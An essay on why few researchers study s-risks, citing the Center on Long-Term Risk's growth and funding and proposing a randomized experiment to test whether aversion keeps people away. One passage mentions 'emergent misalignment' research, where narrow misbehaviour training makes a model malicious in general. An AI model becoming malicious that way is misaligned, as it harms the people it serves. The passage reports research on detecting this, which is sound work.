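S-risk research has grown a great deal from almost nothing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* (2026) page, volunteers did all of the center's work in 2013, and its expenses in 2014 were $28,422. In 2025 a record number of people applied to its summer fellowship, which the center deliberately limited to four fellows. So at least some of the shortage of researchers comes from too few places and mentors rather than too few willing people.

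Mainstream researchers have also taken up some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) work. CLR researchers helped discover "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it malicious in general. CLR cares about this because it thinks malicious AI personalities are especially likely to cause s-risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both did follow-up studies, but they had good reasons to do so apart from s-risks, since neither wants to sell a malicious chatbot.

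This is hard to reconcile with the idea that s-risks are too horrible for anyone to study or fund, but it is compatible with a milder aversion. If reluctance halves the number of people who choose a subject each year, the subject can still grow as fast as the rest of the field, at half the size it would otherwise be. Macroscopic's giving may roughly triple in 2026, but Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety may also more than double.

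Some of the money also comes from a small circle of people. Jonas Vollmer, who co-founded Macroscopic, was a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2021 along with Daniel and Baumann, according to its *Transparency* (2021) page. These people had plainly overcome any aversion they felt, so we can infer little from their commitment about anyone else's. Macroscopic invested early in Anthropic, and Anthropic's success may explain the increase in Macroscopic's giving better than any change in attitudes to suffering.

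A lack of money can also shrink the field. After a funding shortfall, the Center on Long-Term Risk cut its planned 2023 budget by 30% and staff took voluntary pay cuts. Someone who saw only the drop in activity might have attributed it to burnout.

### A way to separate the explanations

A survey could ask alignment researchers how likely they think s-risks are, whether anyone can reduce them, how bad they would be compared with extinction, and whether alignment research already covers them. It could also ask how distressing they would expect s-risk research to be. If expected distress predicted who was unwilling to do this research, even among people who gave the same answers to the other questions, that would be evidence that aversion helps explain their unwillingness. But fear might already have influenced those other answers, for example by making s-risks seem less likely.

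An experiment could avoid much of this problem by offering researchers the same paid, month-long project on how AI systems respond to threats. The organisers would randomly assign each person one of three descriptions:

1. The project will help AI systems cooperate.
2. The project will reduce s-risks, which the description defines in one dry sentence.
3. The project will reduce s-risks, and a short story shows what one victim would go through.

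All three groups would get the same pay, technical details and estimate of the project's chance of success. The s-risk groups would also get the same estimate of how likely s-risks are. If people turned down the dry s-risk version more often than the cooperation version, the cause could be their values, disbelief or fear of seeming weird. Offering some people anonymity would help show whether fear of seeming weird played a part.

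The story tests for aversion because it adds no evidence about probability or tractability. People who stay away because of doubts about either should respond to it much as they do to the dry version. If aversion keeps people away, readers of the story should rate s-risks as more important but be less willing to work on them. Vinding cites research in which people who saw others in pain made more sympathetic moral judgements, so the higher importance ratings are plausible. If the story made people more willing to work on s-risks instead, numbness would be a better explanation than horror.

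With 200 researchers in each group, a fall in acceptance from 30% for the dry version to 18% for the story would be unlikely to happen by chance. The organisers would have to warn people that they might read something disturbing and let them leave at any point. They should warn everyone before assigning the descriptions, so that the warning doesn't put off one group more than another. They should also count the people who leave as soon as they see the warning, as the LessWrong commenter probably would.
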